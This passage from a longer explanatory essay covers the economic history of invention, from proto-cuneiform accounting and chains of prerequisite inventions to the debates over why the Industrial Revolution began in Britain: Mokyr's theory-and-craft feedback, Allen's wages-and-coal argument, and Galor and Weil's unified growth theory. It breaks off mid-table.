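Even if the German signs recorded something, they did not develop. Bentz and Dutkiewicz found that the amount of information they carried did not change significantly over roughly 10,000 years, after which the signs disappeared. Proto-cuneiform first appeared about 35,000 years after the oldest German signs and became true writing within about a thousand years. The two probably developed differently because people needed to record different things.

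In a band of a few dozen people, everyone knows who killed the deer and who owes whom a favour. A few notches are enough to count days or animals, and the person who made them can explain what they mean. The officials of an early city such as Uruk, in what is now Iraq, had to keep track of grain, sheep and labour for thousands of people, most of whom they did not know. A delivery might come months after it was promised, and a different official might have to check it, so officials could no longer rely on memory or on marks that only their maker could explain.

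The archaeologist Denise Schmandt-Besserat argues that accounting in the region began long before cities. Farmers there used small clay tokens from about 8000 BC, and she thinks each one stood for a quantity of some product. Later accountants sealed tokens inside hollow clay balls and pressed marks on the outside to show what was in them. Once the marks recorded the number, the tokens were unnecessary, and a flat tablet could replace the ball. Many scholars accept this as the origin of the number signs, but her claim that the signs for goods also came from the tokens is much more controversial.

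The first tablets were mostly numbers. One has two signs of one kind, five of another and a picture of a jar. If those number signs had the values that similar signs had later, it records 25 jars, though Bentz and Dutkiewicz warn that the values are uncertain for so early a tablet. The list of known signs then grew very quickly:

| Period | Number signs | Signs for goods and other things | Total |
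|---|---|---|---|
| 3500–3350 BC | 39 | 8 | 47 |
| 3200–3000 BC | 105 | 733 | 838 |

Scribes who drew the same signs every day simplified them until they no longer looked like the things they stood for. This made it easier to use a sign for its sound. "Life" is hard to draw, but in Sumerian, the language of the region, the word for it sounded like the word for "arrow", so a scribe could write "life" by drawing an arrow. By about 2500 BC scribes could write Sumerian as people spoke it. Whether writing is 5,500 or 4,500 years old therefore depends on whether accounts count as writing.

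Accounting did not produce writing everywhere. The oldest surviving Chinese texts are mostly questions to ancestors and gods, carved on bone and turtle shell. The Inca governed millions of people with records on knotted cords and, as far as anyone can tell, never wrote down their language. But people invented writing independently only three or four times, perhaps five, and always in farming societies.

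Writing cannot explain why farming came so late, because it appeared about 6,000 years after the first farms. It could have sped up later change, but its effect would have been gradual at first, because only a small minority could read for most of its history and every copy had to be made by hand until printing.

### Inventions that need other inventions

Writing needed cities, cities needed farms, and farms probably needed settled people. Many inventions depend on earlier ones in this way, and an inventor who is too early may gain nothing. Craftsmen in ancient Mexico made small clay animals that rolled on wheels, yet nobody there built carts. Renfrew suspects this was because they lacked draught animals.

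A cart's axle has to be straight and nearly round, and it has to fit the hole in the wheel precisely, because the wheel jams if the fit is too tight and wobbles if it is too loose. Some archaeologists think that carpenters could do such precise work only with metal chisels. Metalworkers needed very hot fires, and Renfrew thinks they learned from potters how to control them. The potters' kilns had developed from ovens for bread and grain. A cart also needs firm ground or a road, and a load heavy enough to justify building it, such as a harvest.

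The table gives approximate dates for one version of this chain. The date for the wheel comes from the oldest good evidence, and moving it a few centuries either way would not change the argument.

| Step | Date (BC) | Years since the step before |
|---|---|---|
| First villages in the Levant | 12,500 | – |
| First farming economy | 9500 | 3,000 |
| Pottery and domesticated cattle in the Middle East | 7000 | 2,500 |
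| Copper and gold goods at Varna | 4500 | 2,500 |
| Wheeled vehicles | 3500 | 1,000 |

No single wait is longer than 3,000 years, but together they add up to 9,000. The real history did not strictly follow this sequence. Foragers in Japan made pottery without farming, and some of the oldest surviving wooden wheels come from Alpine villages where people still worked mostly with stone axes, so metal tools may have made wheels easier to build without being essential. Carts can cross dry, open country without roads, but roads greatly increased the number of places where a cart was useful.

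Chains of inventions take a long time because people can't take one step until they have finished the one before. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in any century that somebody takes the next step, so each step takes 2,000 years on average. An invention that needs five steps in order would then take an average of 10,000 years. If people could work on all five at once, they would finish the last one after about 4,500 years on average. Having to take the steps in order more than doubles the delay, even though people are equally inventive in both cases. Isolated groups that lose a skill take longer still, because they have to repeat part of the chain.

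Prerequisites can also explain why invention speeds up. Many inventions combine two older ones, as a cart combines a sledge with wheels. Ten techniques can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. Most pairs are useless, but the number worth trying grows much faster than the number of techniques. A society with few techniques will therefore improve slowly for a long time, however clever its members are.

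This argument does not easily explain the timing of farming, though. Regions that each work through a separate chain of inventions will finish at different times by chance. If a chain has n equal steps, a region's finishing date typically differs from the average by the total wait divided by the square root of n. Farming came 48,500 years after the spread out of Africa, so regions with no contact would each have needed a chain of about 260 steps to finish typically within 3,000 years of the average. Nobody has identified nearly that many inventions that people had to make before they could plant a field, and foragers apparently planted cereals at Ohalo II, which suggests that few were needed. A shared cause such as climate explains the close dates much better.

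## How theory and craft came to improve each other

By 1700, people in Europe and Asia had used writing, metal tools and carts for thousands of years, and windmills for centuries. Yet according to the Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), incomes in England and Sweden had risen and fallen since the early fourteenth century with almost no lasting growth. Over the past 200 years, incomes in both countries have grown by about 1.5 per cent a year, doubling roughly every 47 years.

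In a Malthusian economy, better techniques increase the population rather than people's incomes, which partly explains why early growth did not last. The economic historian Joel Mokyr thinks that invention itself also kept fading. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Sustained economic growth through technological progress* (2025), a survey of Mokyr's work, gives Renaissance Italy and seventeenth-century Holland and Sweden as examples of economies that grew for a time and then stopped growing. In Mokyr's view, such bursts ended because people seldom knew why their techniques worked.

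### Knowing how and knowing why

Mokyr divides what he calls useful knowledge into two kinds. Propositional knowledge is about how nature behaves, such as the fact that air has weight. Prescriptive knowledge is about how to do something, such as a recipe for steel or a set of drawings for a pump. "Theory" and "craft" are short names for them, although his propositional knowledge is broader than modern science. It also includes plant catalogues and theories people once relied on that turned out to be wrong.

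Craft can advance a long way without theory, but the work is harder. Suppose a smith can vary ten things when making steel, such as the ore, the fuel and the time in the fire, and has three choices for each. That makes 59,049 combinations, far too many to try. A smith who knows that the hardness of steel depends largely on how much carbon is left in the iron, and that air burns carbon out of molten iron, can perhaps narrow the ten things to the three that matter most, which leaves 27 combinations.

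Ignorance also wasted money, because before anyone understood energy or the chemical elements, investors could not easily tell a promising machine from a perpetual motion machine, or a new alloy from a recipe for making gold. People may also reject a good technique if nobody can explain it. In the 1840s the physician Ignaz Semmelweis found that far fewer mothers died after childbirth if doctors washed their hands. He could not explain why, many doctors took offence, and he left Vienna in disgrace. Such hygiene became standard only in the late 1870s, after Louis Pasteur and others showed that germs cause disease.

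Craft helps theory too, most obviously by supplying instruments. In his Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation* (2025), Mokyr gives the example of Joseph Jackson Lister, who in 1830 designed a microscope lens that removed much of the blur and false colour of earlier ones. Biologists could then see bacteria clearly, which helped establish the germ theory that Semmelweis had lacked.

Some simple arithmetic shows how such an exchange could either fade or keep going. Let each discovery lead to *a* new techniques on average, and each technique to *b* new discoveries. Then:

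**Discoveries in the next round = a × b × discoveries in this round**

With invented values of 0.6 for a and 1.5 for b, each round of discoveries is nine-tenths the size of the last, so ten discoveries shrink to between three and four after ten rounds. If closer contact between scholars and craftsmen raises a to 0.8, each round is 1.2 times the size of the last, and ten discoveries grow to about 62 after ten rounds. A modest improvement in how well ideas travel between the two groups turns a temporary burst of discovery into lasting growth, even though people are no cleverer.

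Mokyr believes that Europe passed such a threshold in the eighteenth century. *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (Koschnick, 2025) tested this with about 300,000 texts, measuring how original each was and how much theoretical and practical writing influenced each other. In England the feedback between the two turned positive in the second half of the eighteenth century, and patents increased as a result. This is the most direct test of the idea so far, but it covers only what people wrote down, and craftsmen taught much of their skill by demonstration.

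The Nobel committee gave Mokyr half of the 2025 prize in economics "for having identified the prerequisites for sustained growth through technological progress". The other half went to Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt for a mathematical model of how new products displace old ones. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Mokyr's prerequisites are that theory and craft develop together, that there are enough skilled people to put ideas into practice, and that society tolerates the disruption. Conversable Economist's *A Nobel for the Economics of Technology* (2025) called the winners fully deserving but said the committee overstated their work, because nobody has yet fully explained growth driven by innovation.

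### The steam engine

The steam engine is the best-known case of theory and craft improving each other. Pump-makers in seventeenth-century Italy knew that a suction pump could not raise water more than about ten metres, but they did not know why. In 1643 Evangelista Torricelli explained this limit by turning a glass tube full of mercury upside down in a dish of mercury. The mercury in the tube sank to a height of about 76 centimetres, the most that the weight of the air pressing on the mercury in the dish could support. Mercury is 13.6 times as dense as water, so the same pressure supports about 10.3 metres of water.

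In Germany, Otto von Guericke then built a pump that could remove the air from a vessel. When he fitted two metal half-spheres together and pumped out the air, teams of horses could not pull them apart. Air presses on every square metre with the weight of about ten tonnes, so anyone who could make a vacuum cheaply and repeatedly would have a powerful machine.

Denis Papin, a French physicist who had worked with air pumps, saw in 1690 that steam could do this. Water expands about 1,700 times when it boils, so steam that condenses in a closed cylinder leaves almost nothing behind. In 1712 Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Devon, built the first practical engine to work this way, and used it to pump water out of a mine:

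1. Steam from a boiler filled a cylinder beneath a piston.
2. A jet of cold water condensed the steam and left a partial vacuum.
3. The air above pushed the piston down, which pulled one end of a rocking beam.
4. The other end of the beam rose and lifted the pump rods.

With a perfect vacuum on the other side, air would push a piston half a metre wide with a force of about two tonnes. Historians disagree about how much Newcomen knew of Papin's work, so it is uncertain how directly he drew on theory. But his engine depended on air pressure, which scholars had been writing about for more than half a century.

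The engine used enormous amounts of coal. The engineer John Smeaton tested its parts one by one and roughly doubled its efficiency, but he kept the basic design, including its main fault. James Watt, who made instruments for the University of Glasgow, found that fault while repairing a model of the engine in the winter of 1763–64. Each jet of water cooled the cylinder as well as the steam, so the engine wasted much of the next charge of steam reheating the metal.

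Watt measured how much heat steam carries and was surprised to find that boiling away a kilogram of water takes about six times as much heat as bringing it from 10°C to boiling point. Joseph Black, a chemist at the university, had already discovered this "latent heat" and explained it to him. In 1765 Watt thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel that stayed cold, so that the cylinder could stay hot. The change cut coal use by more than half. Watt later denied that Black's theory had given him the idea, but said Black's example had taught him how to reason and experiment.

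Turning the idea into a working product took about ten more years, partly because nobody could make a large cylinder round enough to hold a vacuum. The ironmaster John Wilkinson solved that problem in the mid-1770s with a machine related to one he had designed for boring cannon.

The engine then raised a question for theorists. In 1824 Sadi Carnot, a French engineer, asked how much work anyone could possibly get out of heat. In modern terms, his answer was:

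**Largest share of heat that can become work = 1 − (cold temperature ÷ hot temperature)**

Both temperatures are measured from absolute zero, −273°C. An engine with steam at 100°C and a condenser at 40°C can turn at most 16 per cent of its heat into work. With steam at 180°C and the same condenser, the limit rises to 31 per cent. Carnot wrongly treated heat as a fluid, but his reasoning became part of the foundation of thermodynamics, the science of heat and work.

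Engineers had built high-pressure engines, which use hotter steam, before Carnot explained their advantage. Watt had refused to believe they could work. By the 1890s the order had reversed, and Rudolf Diesel started with thermodynamic theory and designed an engine to suit it. Theory contributed most at the beginning and end of the engine's development. In between, craftsmen did much of the work, and scientists tried to explain the engine they produced.

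### How ideas travelled

Printing made knowledge much easier to find. The economist Jeremiah Dittmar found that European cities that adopted the press early grew faster after 1500. But industry came some 300 years after Gutenberg, so printing was not enough by itself. Renaissance printers sold many technical manuals, yet there were too few skilled mechanics to build what the theorists imagined. Leonardo da Vinci left thousands of sketches of machines, and hardly any were built in his lifetime.

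Scholars also wrote to each other across Europe in a network they called the Republic of Letters. Craftsmen often had good reason to keep their methods secret, but scholars won fame by publishing first. Bodies such as the Royal Society in London, chartered in 1662, and the French Academy of Sciences, founded in 1666, gave scholars places to meet and publish. Some of their members visited workshops, compared methods and wrote down the best ones. Mokyr calls this deliberate effort to connect theory with craft the Industrial Enlightenment.

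Europe's political division helped because no ruler could silence an idea everywhere. Papin was a Protestant, and when France outlawed his religion in 1685 he continued his work in Germany. The French government at first refused to allow official sales of the *Encyclopédie*, a huge collection of scientific and technical knowledge, but a Swiss firm helped publish it. Rulers also competed for talented people and better weapons. The same rivalry did great damage, and Mokyr counts only 60 or 70 years between 1500 and 2000 when Europe was free of major war.

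Inventors faced opposition from neighbours as well as rulers. In 1579 the city council of Danzig reportedly had the inventor of a ribbon loom secretly drowned. Mokyr thinks Britain handled such conflicts better by the eighteenth century, because people who stood to lose from an invention could bargain in Parliament but seldom block it.

Continental Europe was enthusiastic about science too. France was the centre of the Enlightenment, and scientific journals multiplied across the continent. Mokyr attributes Britain's lead mainly to its clockmakers, millwrights, instrument makers and metalworkers. In *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution*, Meisenzahl and Mokyr (2011) studied the lives of 758 such men and one woman, all born before 1830, most of whom made their careers by improving or installing other people's inventions. About two-thirds of the improvers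 had been apprentices, and 40 per cent never took out a patent. More than half of the whole group published on technical subjects or belonged to a scientific or technical society. The share was probably lower among skilled craftsmen in general, because people who published or joined societies were more likely to have biographies.

### Subscribers to the *Encyclopédie*

If knowledge of theory helped industry, places where more people had it should have grown faster once there were new machines to adopt. Squicciarini and Voigtländer tested this in France in *Human Capital and Industrialization* (2014), using subscriptions to a cheaper edition of the *Encyclopédie* printed between 1777 and 1779. One of its publishers had secretly kept a list of sales, which recorded 7,081 subscriptions in France. The set still cost about 26 weeks of a carpenter's wages, so the buyers were a small elite.

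The two economists matched the list to 193 cities, of which 85 had subscribers. Between 1750 and 1850, the typical city with subscribers grew by about 67 per cent and the typical city without them by about 30 per cent. Bigger cities are more likely to have at least one subscriber, so the economists also compared cities of similar size that were close together. Those with subscribers still grew more, by 16 to 28 per cent over the century. Cities with more subscribers per person also grew faster. Between 1700 and 1750, before French industry took off, growth did not differ significantly between cities with and without subscribers.

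Places with higher literacy were richer but did not grow faster. This fits Mokyr's view that a small group with advanced knowledge mattered more than the average level of education.

Neither total book sales nor the number of noble families predicted growth, so it is unlikely that places with many subscribers grew just because rich people there could afford to invest. In an 1840s survey of about 14,000 firms, those in places with many subscribers were more productive in industries with many new inventions but not in older ones, which suggests that technology mattered. Cities that already had scientific societies before 1750 also grew faster. This makes it less likely that growth before 1777 created the demand for the books.

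Squicciarini and Voigtländer treat subscriptions as a sign that knowledgeable people lived in a city and do not claim that the books themselves caused growth. Rosenberger argues in a later thesis that the books did cause growth, on the grounds that sales depended partly on whether a local bookseller happened to have good access to the publishers. Either way, France at first relied largely on British machines, so these results are much better evidence about how industry spread than about how it began.

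### The rise of the engineer

In 1818 Henry Robinson Palmer told the first meeting of what became the Institution of Civil Engineers that an engineer was "a mediator between the Philosopher and the working Mechanic". By "philosopher" he meant what we would call a scientist. People had built bridges and machines for thousands of years, but few had made a living designing them for others.

Hanlon (2022), in *The Rise of the Engineer*, traced the growth of the engineering profession through the occupations British inventors gave in their patent applications. Engineers accounted for almost no patents before 1760, about 10 per cent in the first decade of the nineteenth century, 20 per cent by the 1840s and nearly 30 per cent by the 1860s. Up to 1849 they averaged 2.07 patents each, compared with 1.52 for all inventors, and worked on a wider range of technologies.

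Engineers' patents also seem to have been more valuable. From the 1850s, keeping a patent in force beyond three years cost £50, more than a typical worker earned in a year, and owners paid for only 18 per cent of patents. Patents with an engineer among the inventors were about five percentage points more likely to be renewed than those of inventors who were neither engineers nor manufacturers.

Some inventors began to call themselves engineers partway through their careers. Joseph Bramah, for example, appears in the patent records as a cabinet maker in 1778, an engine maker in 1785 and an engineer only from 1795. Hanlon found that inventors began to patent more, and to work with more partners, once they adopted the title. "Engineer" is therefore less likely to have been just a new label for people who had always invented things, although they may have adopted the title because their careers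 were already going well.

French patents from 1791 to 1843 show no similar rise, and many of the engineers who did patent in France were British. This fits the idea that Britain was better at connecting theory with craft. But a growing economy also pays for more canals, docks and machines, so industrial growth could have partly produced the profession. Engineers were still rare among patentees in the 1760s, which suggests that they did more to sustain that growth than to start it.

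### Rome and Song China

The Roman Empire and China under the Song dynasty (960–1279) had able people, large cities and ingenious machines, but neither had a lasting take-off. If Mokyr is right, both lacked something that eighteenth-century Britain had.

Rome fits this pattern fairly well. In the first century AD, Hero of Alexandria described a hollow ball that spun as steam shot out of two bent pipes. It did no useful work, and nobody is known to have developed it into an engine. Building Newcomen's engine would have required a large piston that fitted its cylinder, and either knowledge of air pressure or a lucky discovery of its effects. According to Mokyr, the Greeks and Romans excelled at geometry, philosophy and architecture but seldom applied their learning to farming, textiles or sources of power. Roman water mills, some of them very large, were among the exceptions.

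The Song are harder to explain. They had printed books, gunpowder, the magnetic compass and a large iron industry. Su Song, a senior official and scholar, directed the building of a water-driven astronomical clock more than ten metres high in the capital, Kaifeng, and wrote an illustrated book about how it worked. So at least some people in Song China combined learning with practical engineering, and they had the means to spread what they knew.

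Mokyr's explanation is that invention in China depended too much on the state and that scholars had too little freedom to compete. Chinese clockmaking did decline later. But the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites the court's decision to end ocean exploration after 1430 as the best illustration of this explanation, and that was about 150 years after the Song dynasty fell. War could also explain the Song case. Invaders captured Kaifeng in 1127 and carried off the clock, and the Mongols conquered the rest of the empire by 1279.

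The economist Justin Yifu Lin has suggested that China led in technology for so long because people invented by trial and error, which gave its huge population a great advantage, as Kremer's model implies. He suggests it then fell behind because it did not adopt planned experiments guided by theory, which depend much less on population size. This would explain how Britain could overtake a far more populous country, which Kremer's model does not explain.

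Comparisons like these can support Mokyr's theory only weakly. His three prerequisites are broad, so a historian who already knows that a society failed can usually find one that it lacked. Holland, for example, had skilled workers, free markets and good scientists, yet its growth faded, which Mokyr attributes to its scholars and craftsmen drifting apart. Levine, in *Can we solve the industrial revolution?*, points out that researchers can compare several separate origins of farming but have only one Industrial Revolution to study.

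### Machines that needed little science

Cotton spinning, the most famous industry of the early Industrial Revolution, owed very little to theory. Richard Arkwright's water frame, patented in 1769, pulled cotton through pairs of rollers, each turning faster than the pair before, and then twisted the thinned fibres into thread. Getting the spacing and speeds right took great skill but no scientific discovery. Meisenzahl and Mokyr's own data support this objection, since only about 10 per cent of the textile inventors published on technical subjects or belonged to a scientific or technical society.

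Mokyr replies that cotton was only one of many industries that changed. Inventors also improved watches, glass, paper, ceramics, shipping and gas lighting, and some of these advances drew more on science than those in cotton did. Even the cotton industry soon needed chemistry. Bleaching cloth with sunlight and sour milk could take months, and as spinning machines produced more yarn, there was more cloth to bleach. In the 1780s the French chemist Claude Berthollet showed that chlorine could bleach cloth far more quickly.

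Mokyr's more important reply is that the lasting growth needs explaining more than the first inventions do. Bursts of invention in other societies had faded, and he thinks this one would also have faded after a few decades if theory had not caught up. One reason to expect such fading is Charles Jones's point that people find the easiest ideas first. Mokyr, in his lecture, compares science to a ladder that keeps getting taller, so that people can reach fruit that was once too high. By his account, the exchange between theory and craft became strong enough to sustain growth only in the early nineteenth century, and science influenced nearly every industry by about 1870.

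Mokyr's theory explains well why growth lasted, and the evidence on engineers fits it. It does not use science to explain why people began to build spinning machines in the 1760s. Mokyr can argue that mechanics like Arkwright's drew on informal knowledge of how materials behave, which counts as propositional knowledge under his definition. But Roman and Chinese craftsmen had such knowledge too. Robert Allen's rival theory, that high wages and cheap coal made British machines worth inventing, deals more directly with how the Industrial Revolution began.

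## How wages, coal and family size made invention pay

A labour-saving machine is worth buying only if the labour it saves costs more than the machine. Robert Allen argues that in the eighteenth century this was true in Britain and almost nowhere else, because British wages were high and British coal was cheap. Inventors in other countries may have been just as able, but people there had little reason to buy such machines. *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature* (Allen 2007) tests this idea on the spinning jenny, the first widely used machine for spinning cotton.

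### The spinning jenny

A woman at a spinning wheel made one thread at a time, drawing out the loose cotton with one hand while the wheel twisted it. The spinning jenny used one wheel to turn a row of spindles, and a sliding bar with clamps drew out the cotton. Its inventor, James Hargreaves, was an illiterate Lancashire weaver. The idea was simple, but he needed about three years and a local merchant's money to make it work. Allen thinks the project cost no more than £500. He asks why anybody would spend that much in Lancashire and not in Bengal, which spun far more cotton.

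A jenny with 24 spindles cost about 70 times as much as a spinning wheel. Most buyers were women who spun part-time at home, so Allen first worked out how much labour the machine would save one of them:

**Days of labour saved per year = Y × D × (1 − 1/P)**

Y is the number of days a year on which she spins, D is the part of a full day she spends at it, and P is how many times as much yarn she makes per hour with the jenny. Allen's most likely values are 250, 0.4 and 3, which give about 67 days. He assumed that the machine would last ten years and that repairs would cost a tenth of its price each year. The rate of return, r, is the interest rate at which ten years of savings are worth exactly what the jenny cost:

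**Price = sum over ten years of (wage × days saved − repairs) ÷ (1 + r)^t**

Here t is the number of years since she bought it. The table shows the calculation for the two countries with the best figures.

| | England | France |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a jenny | 840 pence | 2,800 sous |
| Full day's wage for a spinner | 6.25 pence | 9 sous |
| Price in days' wages | 134 | 311 |
| Labour saved each year | 417 pence | 600 sous |
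| Repairs each year | 84 pence | 280 sous |
| Net saving each year | 333 pence | 320 sous |
| Rate of return | 38% | 2.5% |

Other investments returned about 15 per cent, so the jenny was worth buying in England but not in France. For India, Allen estimated a return of −5.2 per cent, but he had to guess the price of a jenny and women's wages there. When he tried nine combinations of values for D and P, the return in England ranged from 12 to 59 per cent, while in France it reached 15 per cent only once.

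The number of jennies in each country fits these results. Britain had about 20,000 by 1788, while France had about 900 in 1790, nearly all in state-supported factories. The French government had obtained a jenny in 1771 and encouraged people to copy it, so French spinners could have used the machine, but most chose not to. Allen also points out that a hemp-spinning machine invented in thirteenth-century China later fell out of use.

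Three other economists, Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese, objected in 2011 that a poor spinner with a jenny would keep working the same hours and sell more yarn. With Allen's numbers and the same pay per pound of yarn, this assumption raises the French return to about 54 per cent. Allen (2018), in *Spinning their Wheels*, accepts that it is more realistic but replies that spinning is only part of the job. A pound of cotton yarn took about a day to spin by hand and slightly more than a day to clean, comb and wind. The jenny sped up only the spinning. If the same woman does all the work, a jenny lets her make only about 48 per cent more yarn in the same time. By the same arithmetic, the English return is then about 22 per cent, and a French buyer recovers only about half the jenny's price in ten years.

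Allen applies the same reasoning to steam. Early engines burned so much coal that they were profitable mainly at coal mines, where fuel cost almost nothing. Engineers could then improve the engines while they were in use, until they burned little enough to be profitable where coal was expensive. This would explain why steam power began in Britain and why it later spread.

### What spinners were paid

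Allen's argument requires that spinners' labour was expensive. *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, by Humphries and Schneider, collects more than 2,500 records of spinners' pay, many from the account books of employers, workhouses and charities. Most spinners earned 3 to 4 pence a day. Allen had put a full day's earnings at about 8 pence in the mid-eighteenth century, rising to 12 pence in the early 1770s. His higher figures came from pamphleteers and other observers, who tended to report what a strong, hard-working woman could earn. In Humphries and Schneider's records, wages rose by only about 0.3 per cent a year, with no jump before the spinning jenny.

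Allen replied that the low figures support him. He had always assumed that a typical woman spun for 40 per cent of a full day, which would earn her 3.2 pence at a full-day rate of 8 pence. He added that spinning schools taught beginners and charities helped people who could not support themselves, so neither shows what an ordinary spinner could do. He also argued that cheap female labour could not have been the reason to mechanise, because the jenny saved women's labour, and that if low wages had led to machines, the Industrial Revolution should have happened in India.

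In *Losing the Thread*, Humphries and Schneider answered that employers paid by the pound of yarn, so the hours a spinner took made no difference to them. A rise in the price per pound could have driven employers to look for machines, but that price had slowly fallen after allowing for the cost of living. Humphries and Schneider also found that cloth manufacturers in Suffolk met every year to agree on what to pay, which could have kept wages down even when yarn was in demand.

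Part-time work is a plausible explanation for low daily earnings, but it does not explain why the jenny appeared in the 1760s, since the cost of hand spinning was not rising. The jenny may still have been worth buying. In Allen's formula, the return on a jenny depends on how much a woman spins in a year as well as on her wage. At 3.5 pence for a full day, the return is about 12 per cent if she works the equivalent of 100 full days a year, but about 59 per cent if she works 250.

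The comparison with France is less reliable because both wages in the calculation come from Arthur Young, an English travel writer of the kind Humphries and Schneider distrust. They point out that a fair comparison would need records of what French employers paid.

### Skills and wages in the English counties

Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023), in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, found that industry in England grew in counties that began with low wages and many skilled mechanics. If high wages led people to adopt machines, the counties with the highest wages should have industrialised first.

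In the 2020 version of their study, Kelly and colleagues compared the share of men who worked in textiles in 41 counties in 1831 with farm labourers' wages in the 1760s and an estimate of earlier skills. They based that estimate on the number of men over 60 in the 1851 census who worked as toolmakers, mechanics, millwrights and the like, most of whom would have begun their apprenticeships in the 1790s. A county with 10 per cent more skill by this measure had a textile share about 21 per cent larger, and a county with 10 per cent higher wages had one about 44 per cent smaller. Together with access to markets, skills and wages accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation between counties. Literacy, banks and distance from coal explained very little.

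Gloucestershire dominated the English wool industry in the mid-eighteenth century but had few mechanics, and it lost its trade to the factories of West Yorkshire. Kelly and colleagues think that poor farmland kept northern wages low and pushed people into manufacturing. Some of this work, such as watchmaking, taught skills that people could later use to build machines. Skills and wages were poor predictors of where people made shoes or clothes, trades whose methods were not changing. That makes it more likely that the skills mattered because of the new machines.

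The cotton industry was already growing in the 1790s and may have attracted the mechanics. To address this problem, Kelly and colleagues used the fee for becoming an apprentice watchmaker between 1750 and 1779 as an indirect measure of earlier skill, and got similar results. *The Last Crusade*, a critical essay on the study, argues that this may not solve the problem, because the same trade or growing industry that attracted mechanics could also have lowered the fee. *The Wheels of Change* (2022), a study of millwrights, measures skill earlier, using apprenticeships between 1710 and 1750.

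*The Last Crusade* also objects that a comparison of English counties cannot show why Britain industrialised before France. Coal might have been cheap enough throughout England that it did not explain the differences between counties, but still gave the country as a whole an advantage. Similarly, a labourer's wages in Yorkshire could be low by English standards but high by French ones.

Even so, the result fits poorly with Allen's argument, because a southern manufacturer paying higher wages should have had more reason to mechanise than a northern one. Kelly and colleagues also argue that English labourers were paid more than French ones because they got more done, so the same amount of work cost no less in France. Skilled mechanics were cheaper in England, and some moved to France for better pay. An inventor who needed a machine built might therefore have preferred England even if unskilled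 labour cost the same in both countries.

### Coal and the limits of plants

High wages or good mechanics could start a burst of growth, but a shortage of energy might still have ended it. The historian Tony Wrigley describes this problem in a VoxEU article. Before people used much coal, nearly all their energy came from plants, which fed people and animals and supplied firewood. Plants need land, and they capture less than half a per cent of the sunlight that reaches them. Raising more sheep left less land for wheat, and making more iron took more woodland for charcoal. Adam Smith and other economists of the time therefore expected growth to stop.

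Coal is the remains of ancient plants, so burning it gave people energy that had built up over millions of years. It was easy to use for heating salt pans and houses. Smelting iron with coal took much longer to master, because impurities in the coal spoiled the metal. People could not use coal to replace muscle power until they had steam engines. The table shows how energy use in England and Wales changed. A terajoule is about the energy in 35 tonnes of coal.

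| Years | Terajoules a year from all sources | Terajoules a year from coal | Coal's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1561–70 | 65,130 | 6,930 | 11% |
| 1700–09 | 168,940 | 84,000 | 50% |
| 1750–59 | 230,850 | 140,810 | 61% |
| 1800–09 | 517,080 | 408,680 | 79% |
| 1850–59 | 1,835,300 | 1,689,100 | 92% |

In *The Path to Sustained Growth*, Wrigley estimates that all the plants in early modern England and Wales might have captured as much energy in a year as 56 million tons of coal contain. People could have used only a small part of that energy, since much of it was in leaves, roots and weeds. By the 1850s they were getting roughly as much energy each year from coal as all those plants had captured, so growth on this scale would have been impossible without coal.

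In *The Great Divergence* (2000), the historian Kenneth Pomeranz argued that Britain escaped the shortage of land through coal and through its colonies and trade across the Atlantic. He thought the richest parts of China had been about as prosperous as England in 1750 but lacked both advantages. China had plenty of coal, but most of it was far from the Yangtze delta, where much of the country's industry was.

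To compare the two advantages, Pomeranz estimated how much British land it would have taken to replace each import, and the woodland it would have taken to replace coal. The Victorian Web gives his figures for about 1830, when Britain had some 44 million acres of farmland and forest:

| Source | Equivalent in British land |
|---|---|
| American cotton | 23 million acres of sheep pasture |
| Coal | 15 million acres of forest |
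| West Indian sugar | at least 2 million acres of wheat |
| Canadian timber | 1 million acres of woodland |

By this reckoning, imports saved Britain more land than coal did. Theodoridis, Warde and Kander (2018), in *Trade and overcoming land constraints in British industrialization*, point out that the coal figure is for 1815 and that coal use had nearly doubled by 1830, so the figure for 1830 would be almost 30 million acres. The cotton figure is large because it is based on replacing the cotton with wool, which takes about twenty times as much land per ton. Growing the cotton itself would have taken only a little over one million acres.

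Theodoridis and colleagues counted exports as well as imports and found that coal generally saved more land than overseas trade did. For most of the nineteenth century, Britain's exports represented more land than its imports, because it sold so much coal and so many goods made with coal. Cotton still mattered, since Britain could not grow it, and enslaved people in the Americas produced most of it. But Britain's general shortage of land is better evidence that coal was important than that colonies were.

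But coal does not explain why industrialisation began when it did. Coal use per person had roughly doubled every half-century since the 1560s, with no sudden change around 1760. Levine notes that Germany's Ruhr valley also had accessible coal and did not industrialise first. In the county study, being near coal did not help predict where the textile industry grew, because most early mills ran on water. Kelly and colleagues think coal's main early contribution was cheap heat, which over several centuries helped Britain build up its metal trades and so its supply of mechanics.

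### Fewer children and more schooling

Prices, skills and coal might explain why Britain industrialized first. In 2000 the economists Oded Galor and David Weil asked more broadly whether a single set of equations could produce both thousands of years of stagnation and the growth that followed. Galor later called this approach unified growth theory.

Their model begins with the same Malthusian economy as Kremer's, in which population and technology increase together. It adds parents who care about how many children they have and how much those children will earn. Having more children and improving their future earnings both take parents' time.

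When technology changes slowly, children can learn what they need by watching their parents, so schooling adds little to what they earn. Parents spend any extra income on food and on raising more children. When technology changes quickly, old skills lose their value, and educated people adapt more easily. Above a certain rate of change, parents are better off having fewer children and educating them.

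Suppose a couple can spend 30 per cent of their time on their children. If each child takes up 5 per cent, they can have six. If schooling takes up another 5 per cent per child, they can have only three. Educated children then improve technology faster, which makes schooling still more valuable for the next generation.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how suddenly this can begin. In each generation, technology improves by a percentage that depends on population, plus 2 percentage points for every year of schooling the previous generation had. Parents pay for one year of schooling for each percentage point of progress above 5 per cent. The table compares two populations of almost the same size.

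| Generation | Progress if population contributes 4.9% | Schooling | Progress if population contributes 5.1% | Schooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 0 years | 5.1% | 0.1 years |
| 2 | 4.9% | 0 years | 5.3% | 0.3 years |
| 3 | 4.9% | 0 years | 5.7% | 0.7 years |
| 4 | 4.9% | 0 years | 6.5% | 1.5 years |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0 years | 8.1% | 3.1 years |
| 6 | 4.9% | 0 years | 11.3% | 6.3 years |

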